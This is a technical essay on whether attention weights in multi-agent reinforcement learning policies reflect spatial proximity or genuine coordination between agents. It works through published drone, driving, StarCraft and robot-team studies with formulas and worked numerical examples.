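# Proximity and coordination as explanations of attention in learned multi-agent policies

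## Attention weights in multi-agent policies and two ways to read them

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. The agents may be simulated robots, drones, cars or video game units. Many of the neural networks that control them use attention, a mechanism that assigns a weight to each visible agent or object and combines information about them in proportion to those weights. Researchers often plot the weights to explain what a team has learned, and treat a high weight on a teammate as a sign that the two agents are working together.

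Motokawa and Sugawara (2022), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Coordination against Noise*, placed six agents on a grid with 25 scattered objects. Each agent sees only a square of cells around itself and moves one cell at a time. It gains a point for stepping onto an object and loses a point for bumping into a wall or another agent. Suppose one agent puts 0.6 of its attention on the nearest teammate, two cells to its left, and divides the rest among everything else in view. A plot of these weights would look the same under two explanations. The agent may be cooperating by leaving the object between them to the teammate and heading for another one. Or the teammate may just be close, and any agent in that cell would have received the same 0.6.

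### How a network arrives at a weight

An observation is the information one agent receives at one moment, such as the square of cells in the object game. A reward is the number the environment returns after each step. The policy is the learned function that turns an observation into a choice of action, usually by giving each available action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the agent's total reward over an episode, which is one run of the game.

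The network has to divide the observation into pieces before it can apply attention. *STAIRS-Former* (Jeon, Cho and Sung, 2026), which uses a network to play StarCraft skirmishes and similar team games, separates facts about the agent itself, facts about each other agent, and facts about each item in the environment, such as an enemy. A learned linear map turns each piece into an entity token, a vector that represents one agent or object in the policy's input. All entity tokens have the same length. The network uses the same map for all teammates, which lets it handle teams of different sizes.

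An attention head then works on the tokens. From the token $e_i$ of the agent that is about to act, it computes a query, and from the token $e_j$ of each entity in view, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q e_i, \qquad k_j = W_K e_j, \qquad v_j = W_V e_j .$$

The three matrices come out of training. The head multiplies the query with each key to get a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares:

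$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \in \mathcal{N}_i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of entities that agent $i$ attends to, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of agent $i$'s attention, between 0 and 1, that entity token $j$ receives. The blend $c_i$ goes to the layers that choose the action. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use nearly this formula in *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control*, where each drone attends to its six nearest neighbours, but their controller computes a separate query for each neighbour.

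The vocabulary of attention makes it easy to interpret the weights as cooperation before looking at any data. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies* (Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora, 2025) compares the query to a soccer player's question, "Who should I pass to?" The comparison helps illustrate what attention could do, but the head computes a product of two vectors, which can be large because of a teammate's plan, health, position or anything else in its token.

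The weights always sum to one, so each entity's weight depends on the scores of the others. If three neighbours have scores of 2, 1 and 0 (after the division by $\sqrt{d}$), softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third neighbour's score then rises to 2, the first neighbour's weight falls to 0.42, though nothing about the first neighbour has changed. A single entity in view would receive a weight of 1 however unimportant it was. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, describe attention as a closed budget for this reason. They checked the sum in a driving agent with 280 input tokens and found it equal to one at all 3,676 recorded time steps. A weight of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many entities shared the budget. It is nearly twice an even share among six neighbours but well below an even share among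 two.

Networks usually run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and attention weights, and combine their outputs. Published plots often average the weights over heads, as in the driving study, and this can hide a head that behaves quite differently from the rest.

### Attention that acts and attention that only trains

Whether an attention weight is relevant to an agent's decisions depends first on which network it comes from. Many training methods use two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates how much reward an agent can expect from a given point onward, and the training procedure uses that estimate to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. A centralised critic receives the observations and actions of every agent, while each actor may receive only its own agent's observation. The actors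 choose all the actions, and the critic is no longer used once training ends.

The best-known early example is MAAC (multi-actor-attention-critic), a method from 2018. Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put the attention in the critic and left each actor with its own observation. To estimate the value of agent $i$'s action $a_i$ given its observation $o_i$, the critic computes

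$$Q_i = f_i\Big(g_i(o_i, a_i),\; \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j v_j\Big),$$

where $g_i$ encodes the agent's own observation and action, $f_i$ is a small network, and the sum blends information about all the other agents.

In Rover-Tower, one of Iqbal and Sha's test tasks, four rovers cannot see their surroundings, while four towers can locate the rovers and their destinations. The environment randomly pairs each rover with a tower in every episode. The tower can send its rover one of five signals, and both lose more reward the farther the rover is from its destination. Iqbal and Sha plotted one rover's attention weights over the four towers and found them concentrated on its partner, although no training signal specified where the network should attend.

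This plot is better evidence about partnership than many attention plots. Because the pairing is random, the partner is no more likely than any other tower to be the closest, so proximity explains the result poorly. But the weights belong to the critic, and Iqbal and Sha describe them as picking out the agent most relevant to estimating the rover's future returns. The rover's policy receives only its own tower's signal, so it never weighs the four towers against one another. The plot therefore gives real information about who depends on whom, but does not describe any step in how an agent chooses its actions.

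Iqbal and Sha also trained a version with all attention weights fixed and equal. In Cooperative Navigation, it averaged a reward of −1.76 per episode, against −1.74 with learned attention, a difference within the margin of error. It was also competitive in a treasure-collecting task and fell behind only in Rover-Tower. They explain that agents in the first two tasks share rewards, so the critic gains little from attending to some agents more than others. This result is slightly awkward for the cooperative reading, because selective attention helped least in the tasks where the whole team shared its rewards.

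Later writers have not always kept the critic and the agents apart. Motokawa and Sugawara (2023), in *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, credit MAAC with demonstrating how agents "selectively focus on cooperation among themselves". That turns a fact about a training aid into a fact about the agents' conduct. (Their own architecture does place attention in the network that acts, so the same complaint does not apply to it.)

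Some systems use attention in both the actor and the critic. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora gave the two networks of a simulated soccer team separate attention layers, so each moment of play has two sets of weights, which can differ. In the actor, the later layers receive only the output of the attention heads, while in the critic they also receive a player's original encoded information directly.

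The question is whether the attention weights lie on the path from observation to action when the trained team runs, and a network's label is not a reliable guide to the answer. The network that Jeon and colleagues built outputs values, as a critic does, but it outputs one for each action the agent could take, and the agent acts on those values.

### What would change the weight

If attention weights are informative about a policy's behavior, a high weight on a teammate still has two possible explanations. Proximity-driven attention changes with an entity's distance and would be much the same for any similar entity in that place. Coordination-driven attention changes with a partner's role, goal or state in a joint task, even when the distance is fixed, and it affects the action.

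If we replace the teammate two cells to the left with an agent that wanders about and collects nothing, a proximity-driven weight stays near 0.6, but a coordination-driven weight changes because there is no longer anyone to divide the objects with. If we instead move the original teammate three cells further away, still heading for the same object, the proximity-driven weight falls and the coordination-driven weight largely holds. Under the last clause of the definition, a weight that tracked the teammate's goal perfectly but did not affect the choice of action would not count as coordination-driven.

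Attention can reflect coordination with a particular teammate only if the input also identifies that teammate. In the first of Motokawa and Sugawara's two experiments with the object game, one input layer marked the positions of all other agents alike, so the attention weights could not depend on which teammate stood where. In the second, each agent had its own layer, so the weights could depend on this.

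At the other extreme, some tasks have no spatial layout. The agents in *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) play matrix games, which are tables of payoffs for combinations of actions, and attention runs over agent-action pairs. If the weights link one agent's action to another's, proximity cannot be the reason.

Robots, vehicles and StarCraft units have positions in space, and published interpretations of their attention often don't separate proximity from coordination. *Hierarchical GNN-Based Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Queue-Jump Lane and Emergency Vehicle Corridor* (2026) trains vehicles to clear a lane for an emergency vehicle. The attention weights fall roughly exponentially with distance, which the paper interprets as confirming the importance of local interaction. Attention driven by proximity would also fall with distance, so the curve does not confirm cooperation. It is compatible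 with cooperation, since the vehicles that have to move are the ones in the way, and those directly ahead of the emergency vehicle received the highest weights, between 0.3 and 0.5.

Jeon and colleagues go further in interpreting a StarCraft fight with three soldiers on the team. At one step, two of the soldiers give attention weight to the third, which the paper explains as protecting a "weakened ally". Low health is a state in a joint task, so coordination may well drive this attention. But the attention map alone does not show whether a healthy soldier in the same spot would have drawn less attention. It also does not show the purpose of the attention, so protection is a hypothesis about what the two soldiers do next.

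*CoFlow* (2026) includes an attention matrix from a battle with two unit types, Stalkers and Zealots, that splits into one block for each type. *CoFlow* interprets the blocks as selective information sharing between agents. That is plausible, but if units of the same type also move as a group, the blocks could reflect the units' positions.

A weight can have more than one source. Zhou and colleagues fitted a second model to predict the attention weights in their drone swarm from measured quantities. It accounted for about 62% of the variation in the weights in held-out data. A neighbour's distance and its rank by distance dominated the predictions. Weights also rose when a neighbour turned toward the attending drone, when the time to a possible collision shortened, and when a neighbour was about to hit an obstacle, even if the attending drone was itself safe. Zhou and colleagues call these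 patterns associations and leave open whether any of them improves the swarm's performance.

### A neighbour that matters only as an obstacle

Several of those extra ingredients are not obviously coordination either. A drone about to hit a tree will probably swerve, and a nearby drone has good reason to register that whether or not the two are working together. So a neighbour can matter a great deal to the action simply as something to avoid, which is a third possibility besides mere closeness and coordination.

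The clearest case is driving, where the agents that Benabdelouahad and colleagues studied have no team. In the fullest version of the reward, a car loses points for collisions, leaving the road or the route, running red lights, speeding and coming too close to a collision, and gains points for progress and comfort. No term depends on how well other vehicles do. Attention to other vehicles nevertheless rose with collision risk. Across the 31 scenarios in which risk varied enough to measure, the average rank correlation within a scenario was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.13 to 0.44. In the 16 scenarios with the strongest link, the share of attention on other vehicles rose from 3.9% at low risk to 6.8% at high risk. The number of nearby vehicles explained almost none of the effect. Distance may explain more of it, because the risk measure combines distance with closing speed.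 Benabdelouahad and colleagues claim only that the reward shapes where attention goes, not that the weights explain the car's decisions, which has long been disputed.

Ruling out pure proximity therefore does not establish coordination. If two neighbours are equally distant, but one is on a collision course with the agent and the other is moving away, a non-cooperative policy may well give the first more weight, and its action may well depend on that neighbour. The difference in weight counts as coordination only if it depends on the neighbours' roles in a joint task.

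The object game is close to this line. One collision cancels the gain from one object, so an agent has good reason to keep track of nearby agents. What Motokawa and Sugawara call coordination is mostly an agent leaving an object alone when a working teammate is about to take it. But each agent earns reward only for its own objects, and a purely selfish agent would do the same, since racing for an object that another agent will reach first wastes steps and risks a collision. The resulting division of labour is real and useful, but it does not require any agent to help another.

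### What a wrong reading costs

An operator who mistakes avoidance for coordination will expect a team to do things it cannot. Agents that only avoid each other look orderly as long as nothing goes wrong, but they have not learned to take over a failed teammate's area or wait for a late partner.

Zhou and colleagues tested the first of these abilities without relying on attention. They removed one drone from each of two groups during an exploration task, and the remaining six still covered 98.2% of the area. However, a separate planner supplied the goals in that task and the learned policy handled only local motion, so a plot of attention over six neighbours would be unlikely to fully explain how the swarm made up for its losses.

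This mistake is possible even when policies score highly. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) audited policies in 37 scenarios from widely used cooperative benchmarks. They measured two ways in which agents' actions depended on one another. In the first, agents' simultaneous actions match more than their observations explain, as when each heads for a different landmark out of fixed habit. In the second, an agent responds over time to what its partner has done. Coordination was common, but it frequently took the first form, which they call "brittle" and which tends to fail when an agent meets an unfamiliar partner. The audit examined behaviour, not attention weights, but it shows that a good score is little guide to how agents coordinate.

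*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports a more extreme finding, that agents that train together can learn to ignore their observations entirely. An attention layer in such a policy would still produce weights that sum to one, and a plot of them could still show one teammate receiving the most weight.

An engineer who decides that attention weights reflect only proximity can also go wrong, by cutting the policy's input to the nearest few agents to save computation. That could be harmless in a flock, but in a task like Rover-Tower, where the one agent that matters can be anywhere on the map, it could remove the partner from view. Developers often have little other evidence about how a policy works. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) describes work on interpreting such systems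 as "anecdotal", so an attention plot may be the only look anyone takes inside a policy before using it.

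## How nearness gets into attention weights

Distance can affect an attention weight in at least six ways. Designers build in three, by limiting the input to nearby agents, blocking attention beyond a radius, or adding a distance term to the scores. The others come from training. A network can learn scores that fall with distance, ignoring close neighbours can lower the reward, and in many tasks the agents worth cooperating with are usually close. Many systems combine several of these.

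### Leaving distant agents out of the input

An agent without an entity token cannot receive attention. *Latent Activation Editing* (2025), which adjusts a trained drone policy to make it safer, starts from a policy whose input for each drone includes the relative positions and velocities of only its two nearest neighbours. The policy works in simulation with up to 32 drones, and in a team of that size each drone's input omits 29 of the other 31.

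Suppose a network with this kind of input always split its attention evenly between the two neighbours. A plot of attention against distance for the whole team, with drones missing from the input counted as zeros, would fall steeply even though the network had learned no preference for closer drones. The cut-off also causes sudden jumps in the weights. When a third drone becomes slightly closer than the second, its weight rises from 0 to 0.5 and the second's drops to 0, even if both moved only a few centimetres and neither changed its role.

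Plotting only the agents in the input removes the artificial zeros, but it also narrows the range of distances. A partner that moves out of the nearest few disappears from the data just when its weight would be most informative.

In *Collective Intelligence for 2D Push Manipulations with Mobile Robots* (2022), robots cooperate to push objects, and each robot attends only to its own data and that of its nearest neighbour. A high weight on the neighbour therefore cannot show that the policy prefers this teammate to any other.

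### Masks that end attention at a radius

A mask leaves all agents in the input but blocks attention between some pairs. *MAST* (Owerko, Vatnsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-agent spatial transformer, a network of stacked attention layers for large robot teams. In one task, 100 robots in a square kilometre have to divide 100 goals among themselves without a central server. Each robot observes its three closest robots and three closest goals, encodes these observations as a vector, and shares it with other robots. The network learned by imitating a central planner that assigns goals to minimise the total squared distance travelled.

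The mask $M_{ij}$ is 1 if robots $i$ and $j$ are less than a radius $R_{\text{att}}$ apart, and 0 otherwise. If $a_{ij}$ is the score and $x_j$ is robot $j$'s vector, the output of the attention layer is

$$y_i = \frac{\sum_j M_{ij} \exp(a_{ij})\, V x_j}{\sum_j \exp(a_{ij})}.$$

In this formula the mask appears only in the numerator. If four robots have equal scores and two are inside the window, those two get weights of 0.25 each, so the weights sum to 0.5 instead of 1. The more common version also masks the denominator, which gives them 0.5 each. Owerko and colleagues say the window avoids computing scores for distant robots, but the printed denominator would still require those scores, so their code probably masks both. The difference affects how the weights should be interpreted, because under the printed formula a robot outside the window lowers the weights of those inside it.

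They tried window radii of 250, 500 and 1,000 metres, as well as no limit. With 100 robots, the number used in training, their preferred position encoding worked well at every radius. In larger teams, models with wider windows generally lost more performance, and 250 metres gave the best balance. They trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The argument for the window is that it helps the policy scale, which is little evidence of which robots cooperate.

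A second mask has a similar effect. In the goal task, each robot can receive messages directly from its three nearest robots, and during training the mask blocks attention between two robots unless a chain of these links connects them. Owerko and colleagues point out that two robots are less likely to be connected the farther apart they are. Attention would therefore favour nearby robots even without a radius.

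Some correlations between proximity and attention weights are less surprising than they look. *Policy Gradient with Self-Attention for Model-Free Distributed Nonlinear Multi-Agent Games* (2025) argues that attention suits robot teams whose links depend on proximity, because proximity "correlates with the learned attention weights." If the links already exclude distant robots, part of that correlation existed before training.

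One robot can also influence another when the attention weight between them is zero. In the goal task, the network has four attention layers with a 250-metre window, so information can travel up to a kilometre by passing through robots in between. For a second task, in which robots spread out to monitor an area, the network has eight layers with a 256-metre window, and Owerko and colleagues put its reach at 2,048 metres. A plot of one layer's weights would not show this longer-range influence.

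### Distance terms added to the scores

A softer method is to add a number to each score before the softmax. Cao, An and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Bodies*, use this in a policy for simulated humanoids of different sizes and strengths that carry tables together. When humanoid $i$ attends to its teammates, the weight on teammate $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + b_{ij})}{\sum_r \exp(q_i \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d} + b_{ir})}.$$

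A small learned network computes the bias $b_{ij}$ from the distance between the two humanoids, how fast they are closing on each other, and how much their assigned places at the table overlap. Raising a teammate's bias by 1 multiplies its term in the fraction by about 2.7. If two teammates have equal query-key products and one has a bias higher by 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

A radius mask always favours close teammates, but training could make this bias favour the teammate on the opposite side of the table. To find out which teammates it favours, we would have to plot the learned bias against distance while holding the other two quantities fixed.

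The overlap term is the closest of the three to a role in the joint task, since it concerns who grips the table where, but it also depends on distance. The system assigns each humanoid a distribution over 16 contact points, using scores that fall with the humanoid's distance from each point. Learned terms then adjust the scores for the direction of approach and the humanoid's body. Two humanoids on the same side of the table will therefore tend to overlap more than two on opposite sides. Because a teammate's role depends partly on where it stands, proximity and coordination are harder to separate here.

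Cao and colleagues retrained the policy without this bias. Averaged over teams of two, four and eight, its success rate fell from 93.0% to 87.4%, and from 89.8% to 82.1% with bodies that had not appeared in training. The bias was clearly useful, but the test removed distance, closing speed and overlap together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The retrained policy could still learn to use distance, since each teammate's token includes its relative position.

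Owerko and colleagues' network puts positions into the scores with rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key by angles that depend on each robot's position. The score therefore depends on the displacement between the two robots, not on where they are on the map. It is built from waves of different lengths, the longest about as wide as the training area, so it can rise as well as fall with distance, and training determines whether close robots get higher scores. The score can also differ between a robot to the north and one equally far to the east.

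### Distance kernels that the network can learn

Even without a mask or a bias, an ordinary query-key product can reproduce a distance kernel, which is a function that turns the distance between two points into a weight. The best-known example is the Gaussian kernel, where the score is minus the squared distance divided by $2\sigma^2$. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly attention falls off. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the positions of the two agents, expanding the square gives

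$$-\frac{\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{p_i \cdot p_j}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert p_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert p_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The last term depends only on the agent that is attending, so it is the same for every neighbour. In the softmax it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. An attention head can produce the other two terms with

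$$q_i = \sqrt{d}\left(\frac{p_i}{\sigma^2},\; -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad k_j = \left(p_j,\; \lVert p_j \rVert^2\right),$$

since $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ is then exactly their sum.

If $\sigma = 2$ and three neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, their scores are −1/8, −4/8 and −16/8. The exponentials of these scores are about 0.88, 0.61 and 0.14, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.54, 0.37 and 0.08.

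If the agent is at position 10 on a line and its neighbours are at 11, 12 and 14, the query-key scores are 12.375, 12 and 10.5. Each is 12.5 higher than the corresponding Gaussian score. This shared term cancels, so the query and key give the same weights as the Gaussian scores. The calculation doesn't use the neighbours' roles or goals.

The key has to contain the squared length of the neighbour's position. A linear map cannot compute a square, so this number has to be in the input, or an earlier nonlinear layer has to approximate it. Without it, the remaining term $p_i \cdot p_j/\sigma^2$ gives scores of 27.5, 30 and 35 in the same example, and the farthest neighbour gets more than 99% of the attention. More generally, *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) states that softmax attention on raw vectors matches Gaussian weights if all the vectors have the same length and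 the temperature (the number that divides the scores) is suitable. If the lengths differ, long vectors can get most of the attention.

Many robot policies receive positions relative to the attending agent, which puts that agent at the origin. The product $p_i \cdot p_j$ is then zero, and the squared length of the neighbour's relative position is its squared distance, so the query only has to supply a constant. This makes a distance kernel easy to represent, provided the layers before the attention head can approximate squaring.

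*Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin, 2026) shows that one step of the Motsch–Tadmor model of flocking is exactly the computation of a single attention head. In that model, each bird adjusts its velocity towards an average of the others' velocities, with weights that depend on distance and sum to one, and no bird has a particular partner. An attention head can therefore produce orderly group motion without representing anything about which agents are working together.

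A network may be able to represent a kernel without learning it in training. But *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, gradient descent (the standard method for adjusting a network's weights) can teach a single softmax attention layer to answer a query using its nearest labelled example. The neighbours in the proof are data points, and there are no rewards or actions, so the result makes learned distance kernels in robot policies plausible but does not show that they are common.

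Learned attention weights may depend on more than distance. In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the researchers recorded a drone policy's attention weights at one moment of flight, then recomputed them with the relative velocities of all neighbours set to zero in the input. The new weights were much more uniform. In the original snapshot, drones flying towards the attending drone seemed to get more weight than closer drones flying away from it. Weights based only on distance would not have changed with the velocities, so the policy had learned something closer to a measure of collision risk, which is still not coordination.

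### Rewards that make closeness costly

The reward can explain why training would produce such a measure. The drone policy in *Latent Activation Editing* loses reward for collisions and near-misses with other drones. Only a drone that is close, or soon will be, can cause these losses. The policy therefore gains by using information about such drones, whether or not they are relevant to its own goal.

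Benabdelouahad and colleagues studied the effect of rewards on attention most directly, by comparing three driving agents with the same architecture and training data but different rewards. Each agent's 280 input tokens included the 8 nearest road users at five points in time, 200 points describing the road, and 10 points along the planned route. The basic reward only penalised collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The minimal reward added a penalty for leaving the route and a bonus for progress along it. The complete reward also covered comfort and speeding, and added a penalty that grew as the car's time to collision fell further below 1.5 seconds.

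| Reward | Scenarios analysed | Attention to the route | Attention to the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 7.1% | 63.2% |
| Minimal | 50 | 33.5% | 42.7% |
| Complete | 50 | 16.4% | 52.1% |

The agent with no reward for following the route paid little attention to it, as expected, but this result comes from only three scenarios, and the agent crashed in two of them. The comparison between the other two agents uses much more data but is harder to interpret. Both had the same route-following terms in their rewards, yet the agent with the complete reward gave the route half the share of attention that the other agent did. It gave more attention to other road users (5.6% compared with 4.2%), and its share of attention on the road was more than nine percentage points higher.

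The two agents also differed when there was little danger. In 16 of the 26 scenarios with enough calm driving to compare, the agent with the complete reward gave other road users more attention, by an average of 151%. That average excludes the other 10 scenarios, where the gap was absent or reversed. The agents drove differently, so at the same moment they could be at different distances from other cars. But the gap in the 16 scenarios was already present at the first time step, before their driving could separate them, which is the study's best evidence that the reward itself changed attention.

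Benabdelouahad and colleagues describe the reward as the only difference between the two agents, since both started from the same random seed. The shared seed controls for starting weights, but the attention comparison uses only one trained agent per reward. Training several agents on each reward would show how much attention varies by chance.

The link between risk and attention appeared even without the time-to-collision penalty, so a penalty for actual collisions was apparently enough. In the scenarios with the strongest link, the agent with the minimal reward raised its attention to other road users from 2.5% at low risk to 4.6% at high risk. But in one scenario, the correlation between risk and attention to other road users was 0.61 with the complete reward and −0.39 with the minimal one.

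For the complete reward, the correlation between risk and attention averaged 0.291 within scenarios, but was only 0.088 when every time step from all 50 scenarios was pooled. The pooled correlation depends both on whether attention rises as a situation becomes more dangerous and on whether dangerous scenarios have more attention to other road users overall. A busy street may have high attention throughout, even when its risk is low. Calculating the correlation within each scenario removes such differences. Part of the gap also arises because the within-scenario average excludes 19 scenarios in which risk hardly varied.

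The main problem for our purposes is that risk is calculated partly from distance. The formula divides the gap to each nearby road user by the closing speed to estimate the time to collision, then takes the shortest time $T$, in seconds. The risk is $1 - T/3$, with a minimum of 0. If one car is closing on another at a steady 10 metres per second, a gap of 25 metres gives a time of 2.5 seconds and a risk of about 0.17, while a gap of 10 metres gives 1 second and a risk of about 0.67. An agent whose attention responded only to distance would therefore still show a positive correlation between attention and risk.

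Controlling for the number of road users in view reduced the correlation only slightly, from 0.262 to 0.247. But Benabdelouahad and colleagues did not control for distance, and the gaps between cars can differ greatly in scenes with the same number of cars. The results therefore cannot show whether attention follows danger or closeness. Separating the two would require a variant of the matched-distance comparison, using moments with equal distances but different closing speeds.

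### How token counts change the percentages

The percentages in the driving study also depend on how many tokens each category has. Other road users have 40 of the 280 tokens, so an even split across tokens would give them 14.3% of the attention. Their share under the complete reward was 5.6%, and it was only 6.8% at high risk in the most responsive scenarios. The route has 10 tokens, so its 16.4% is more than four times an even share.

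Dividing each share of attention by its number of tokens can change how the shares compare. At high risk, road users' 6.8% spread over 40 tokens is 0.17% per token, while the road's overall average of 52.1% works out to 0.26% per token. By these averages, a road token gets more attention than a road-user token. Benabdelouahad and colleagues report that each road-user token received five to eight times as much attention as a road token during danger, but that was in a single scenario.

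Because the weights have a fixed sum, the halving of attention to the route is also ambiguous. The route was as useful to the car under the complete reward as under the minimal one, but the new reward terms made other tokens more useful. We cannot tell from the shares alone whether the network used the route less or used everything else more.

Adding tokens lowers individual weights as well. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) derives a formula for this in a study of how attention handles longer sequences. If there are $L$ tokens, and the exponentiated scores of the others average $\bar{r}$ times that of the target, the target's weight is

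$$\frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\bar{r}}.$$

Every extra token adds a positive amount to the denominator. If a robot has six neighbours in view, one of them its partner, and $\bar{r}$ is 0.3, the partner gets a weight of 0.4. With twelve neighbours and the same $\bar{r}$, it gets 0.23. Robots often crowd together at doorways or around a shared object, so a partner's weight could fall just as the partner comes closer.

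The total for a category moves in the opposite direction. If all tokens in the driving input had equal scores and absent cars had no tokens, going from two nearby cars to eight would raise the total attention on cars from 4% to 14.3%, which is why it was worth checking for the number of road users. When team size varies, comparing each weight with an even share among the tokens present is a reasonable first correction, though it doesn't correct for distance.

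### Tasks where useful partners are usually near

Sometimes attention should follow distance, because distant agents cannot do much to affect the outcome. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) proves a version of this for teams connected by a network of local links. If each agent's policy looks at others up to $\kappa_\pi$ links away, influence travels at most $\kappa_\pi + 1$ links per time step. Changes more than $\kappa$ links away therefore take time to arrive, and discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, shrinks their effect. The limit on that effect shrinks roughly in proportion to

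$$\gamma^{\kappa/(\kappa_\pi+1)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the number that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay.

This locality can be weak. With $\kappa_\pi = 1$, influence from an agent 20 links away takes about 10 steps to arrive. Discounting over those steps multiplies the upper limit on that influence by 0.35 if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but by 0.90 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. The real influence may fall much faster than the limit, but proving a faster rate needs further assumptions. The argument also requires agents to affect one another only through local links, so it would not apply to Rover-Tower, where a tower can guide a rover anywhere on the map.

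Robots dividing up goals mostly need to coordinate with robots nearby. The planner that Owerko and colleagues' network imitated minimises squared distances, so robots competing for the same goal will usually be near it and near each other. But coordinating with nearby robots is not always enough. The success rate was above 90% when robots and goals started out scattered, but below 80% when they started in clusters of 25. Owerko and colleagues attribute the drop to the communication network splitting into separate groups. A robot in one cluster may then need to coordinate with a robot in another that it cannot communicate with.

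In the table-carrying task, the reward keeps partners close by encouraging the humanoids to stand near the table's edge, space themselves evenly around it and keep their hands on it. Everyone at the table is a partner, and the table's size limits how far apart they can be. Recordings of successful carries would contain few distant partners and no nearby humanoids that aren't partners, so they could not be used to separate the effect of partnership from that of distance.

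Other tasks occasionally separate proximity from coordination more clearly. In *Efficient Multi-robot Exploration via Multi-head Attention-based Cooperation Strategy* (2019), four robots explore an area, and closer pairs generally have larger weights. One robot gives 0.52 of its attention to a nearby robot, 0.35 to a second and 0.13 to a third. The second and third are both far away, but the robot is heading into the area that the second is exploring. The larger weight on the second is consistent with coordination, but the second may also be closer than the third, and the example is a single set of weights.

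The drone pursuit in *DACOOP-A* (2023) comes closer to holding distance fixed. Three pursuers gain 20 points for catching a faster target and lose 20 for a collision. While they are far from the target, each one attends to its nearest teammate. Later, one pursuer has two teammates at similar distances and attends to the one beside the target, who is better placed to help surround the target. Distance to the teammate cannot explain this choice. The policy represents each teammate only by its distance and bearing, so it must have computed which one was beside the target from the geometry of the scene. This is again a single moment, chosen as an illustration, and a pursuer closing in on the target also has reason to avoid hitting the teammate beside the target.

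## Why a high weight need not mean a large effect on the action

Even when distance cannot explain a weight, as in the *DACOOP-A* pursuit, the weight may have little effect on the action. Later steps in the calculation can remove its effect, and earlier steps can change whose information it applies to.

### What the weight multiplies

How much a neighbour adds to the blend depends on its value vector as well as its weight. Suppose one neighbour has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2. The first contributes a vector of length 0.08 to the blend. The second contributes one of length 0.4, which is five times as long, but an attention plot would show only the weights.

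The length of a contribution doesn't settle the matter either. If we remove neighbour $j$ and rescale the other weights so that they sum to one again, the blend $c$ becomes $c'$, and the change is

$$c' - c = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(c - v_j).$$

If the neighbour's value vector $v_j$ equals the blend, the change is zero however large the weight. For example, a head could use distance to set the weights but leave it out of the values. Two teammates in the same condition would then have the same value vector, but the closer one might get a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Removing either one would leave the blend unchanged.

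Further layers then turn the blend into action probabilities. A contribution that raises the scores of all actions equally does not change those probabilities, but if two actions are nearly tied, a small contribution can change which one is more likely.

An attention head's weights sum to one, so the head must assign weight even when there is nothing useful to collect. In language models, this weight often goes to punctuation or other filler. A robot policy may have no filler token, so the weight has to go to a real agent or object. If the head favours close neighbours by default, the nearest teammate could get a high weight just when the head contributes least.

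### Information that arrives by another route

A weight on a neighbour's token measures attention to that neighbour alone only if the token contains no other information. In the goal-sharing network of Owerko and colleagues, information passes from robot to robot through successive layers, so a neighbour's token in the last layer may contain information about a distant teammate. A high weight on that token would look in a plot like attention to a nearby robot, even if the action depended on the distant one.

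Attention rollout can account for this mixing by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers. If robot A gives robot B a weight of 0.5 in the second layer, and B gave robot C a weight of 0.6 in the first, then C gets a share of 0.3 through B. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how attention-based networks fail, points out that rollout assumes tokens mix in proportion to the weights. This assumption fails when the value vectors differ in length.

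Some information never passes through attention. The agents in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning* (Lee, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) have a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. Each agent's own position and direction go straight into this network. Such an agent could walk to a meeting point from memory while its current attention was on something else.

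An input can also have a large effect on the output with hardly any visible attention weight. The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a toy model that is given a row of memory cells and an address, and must output the bit stored at that address. Flipping that bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time. The attention maps showed the lookup clearly when the memory was small, but in a larger version the final query barely concentrated on the correct cell for most addresses, even though the model still found the right bit.

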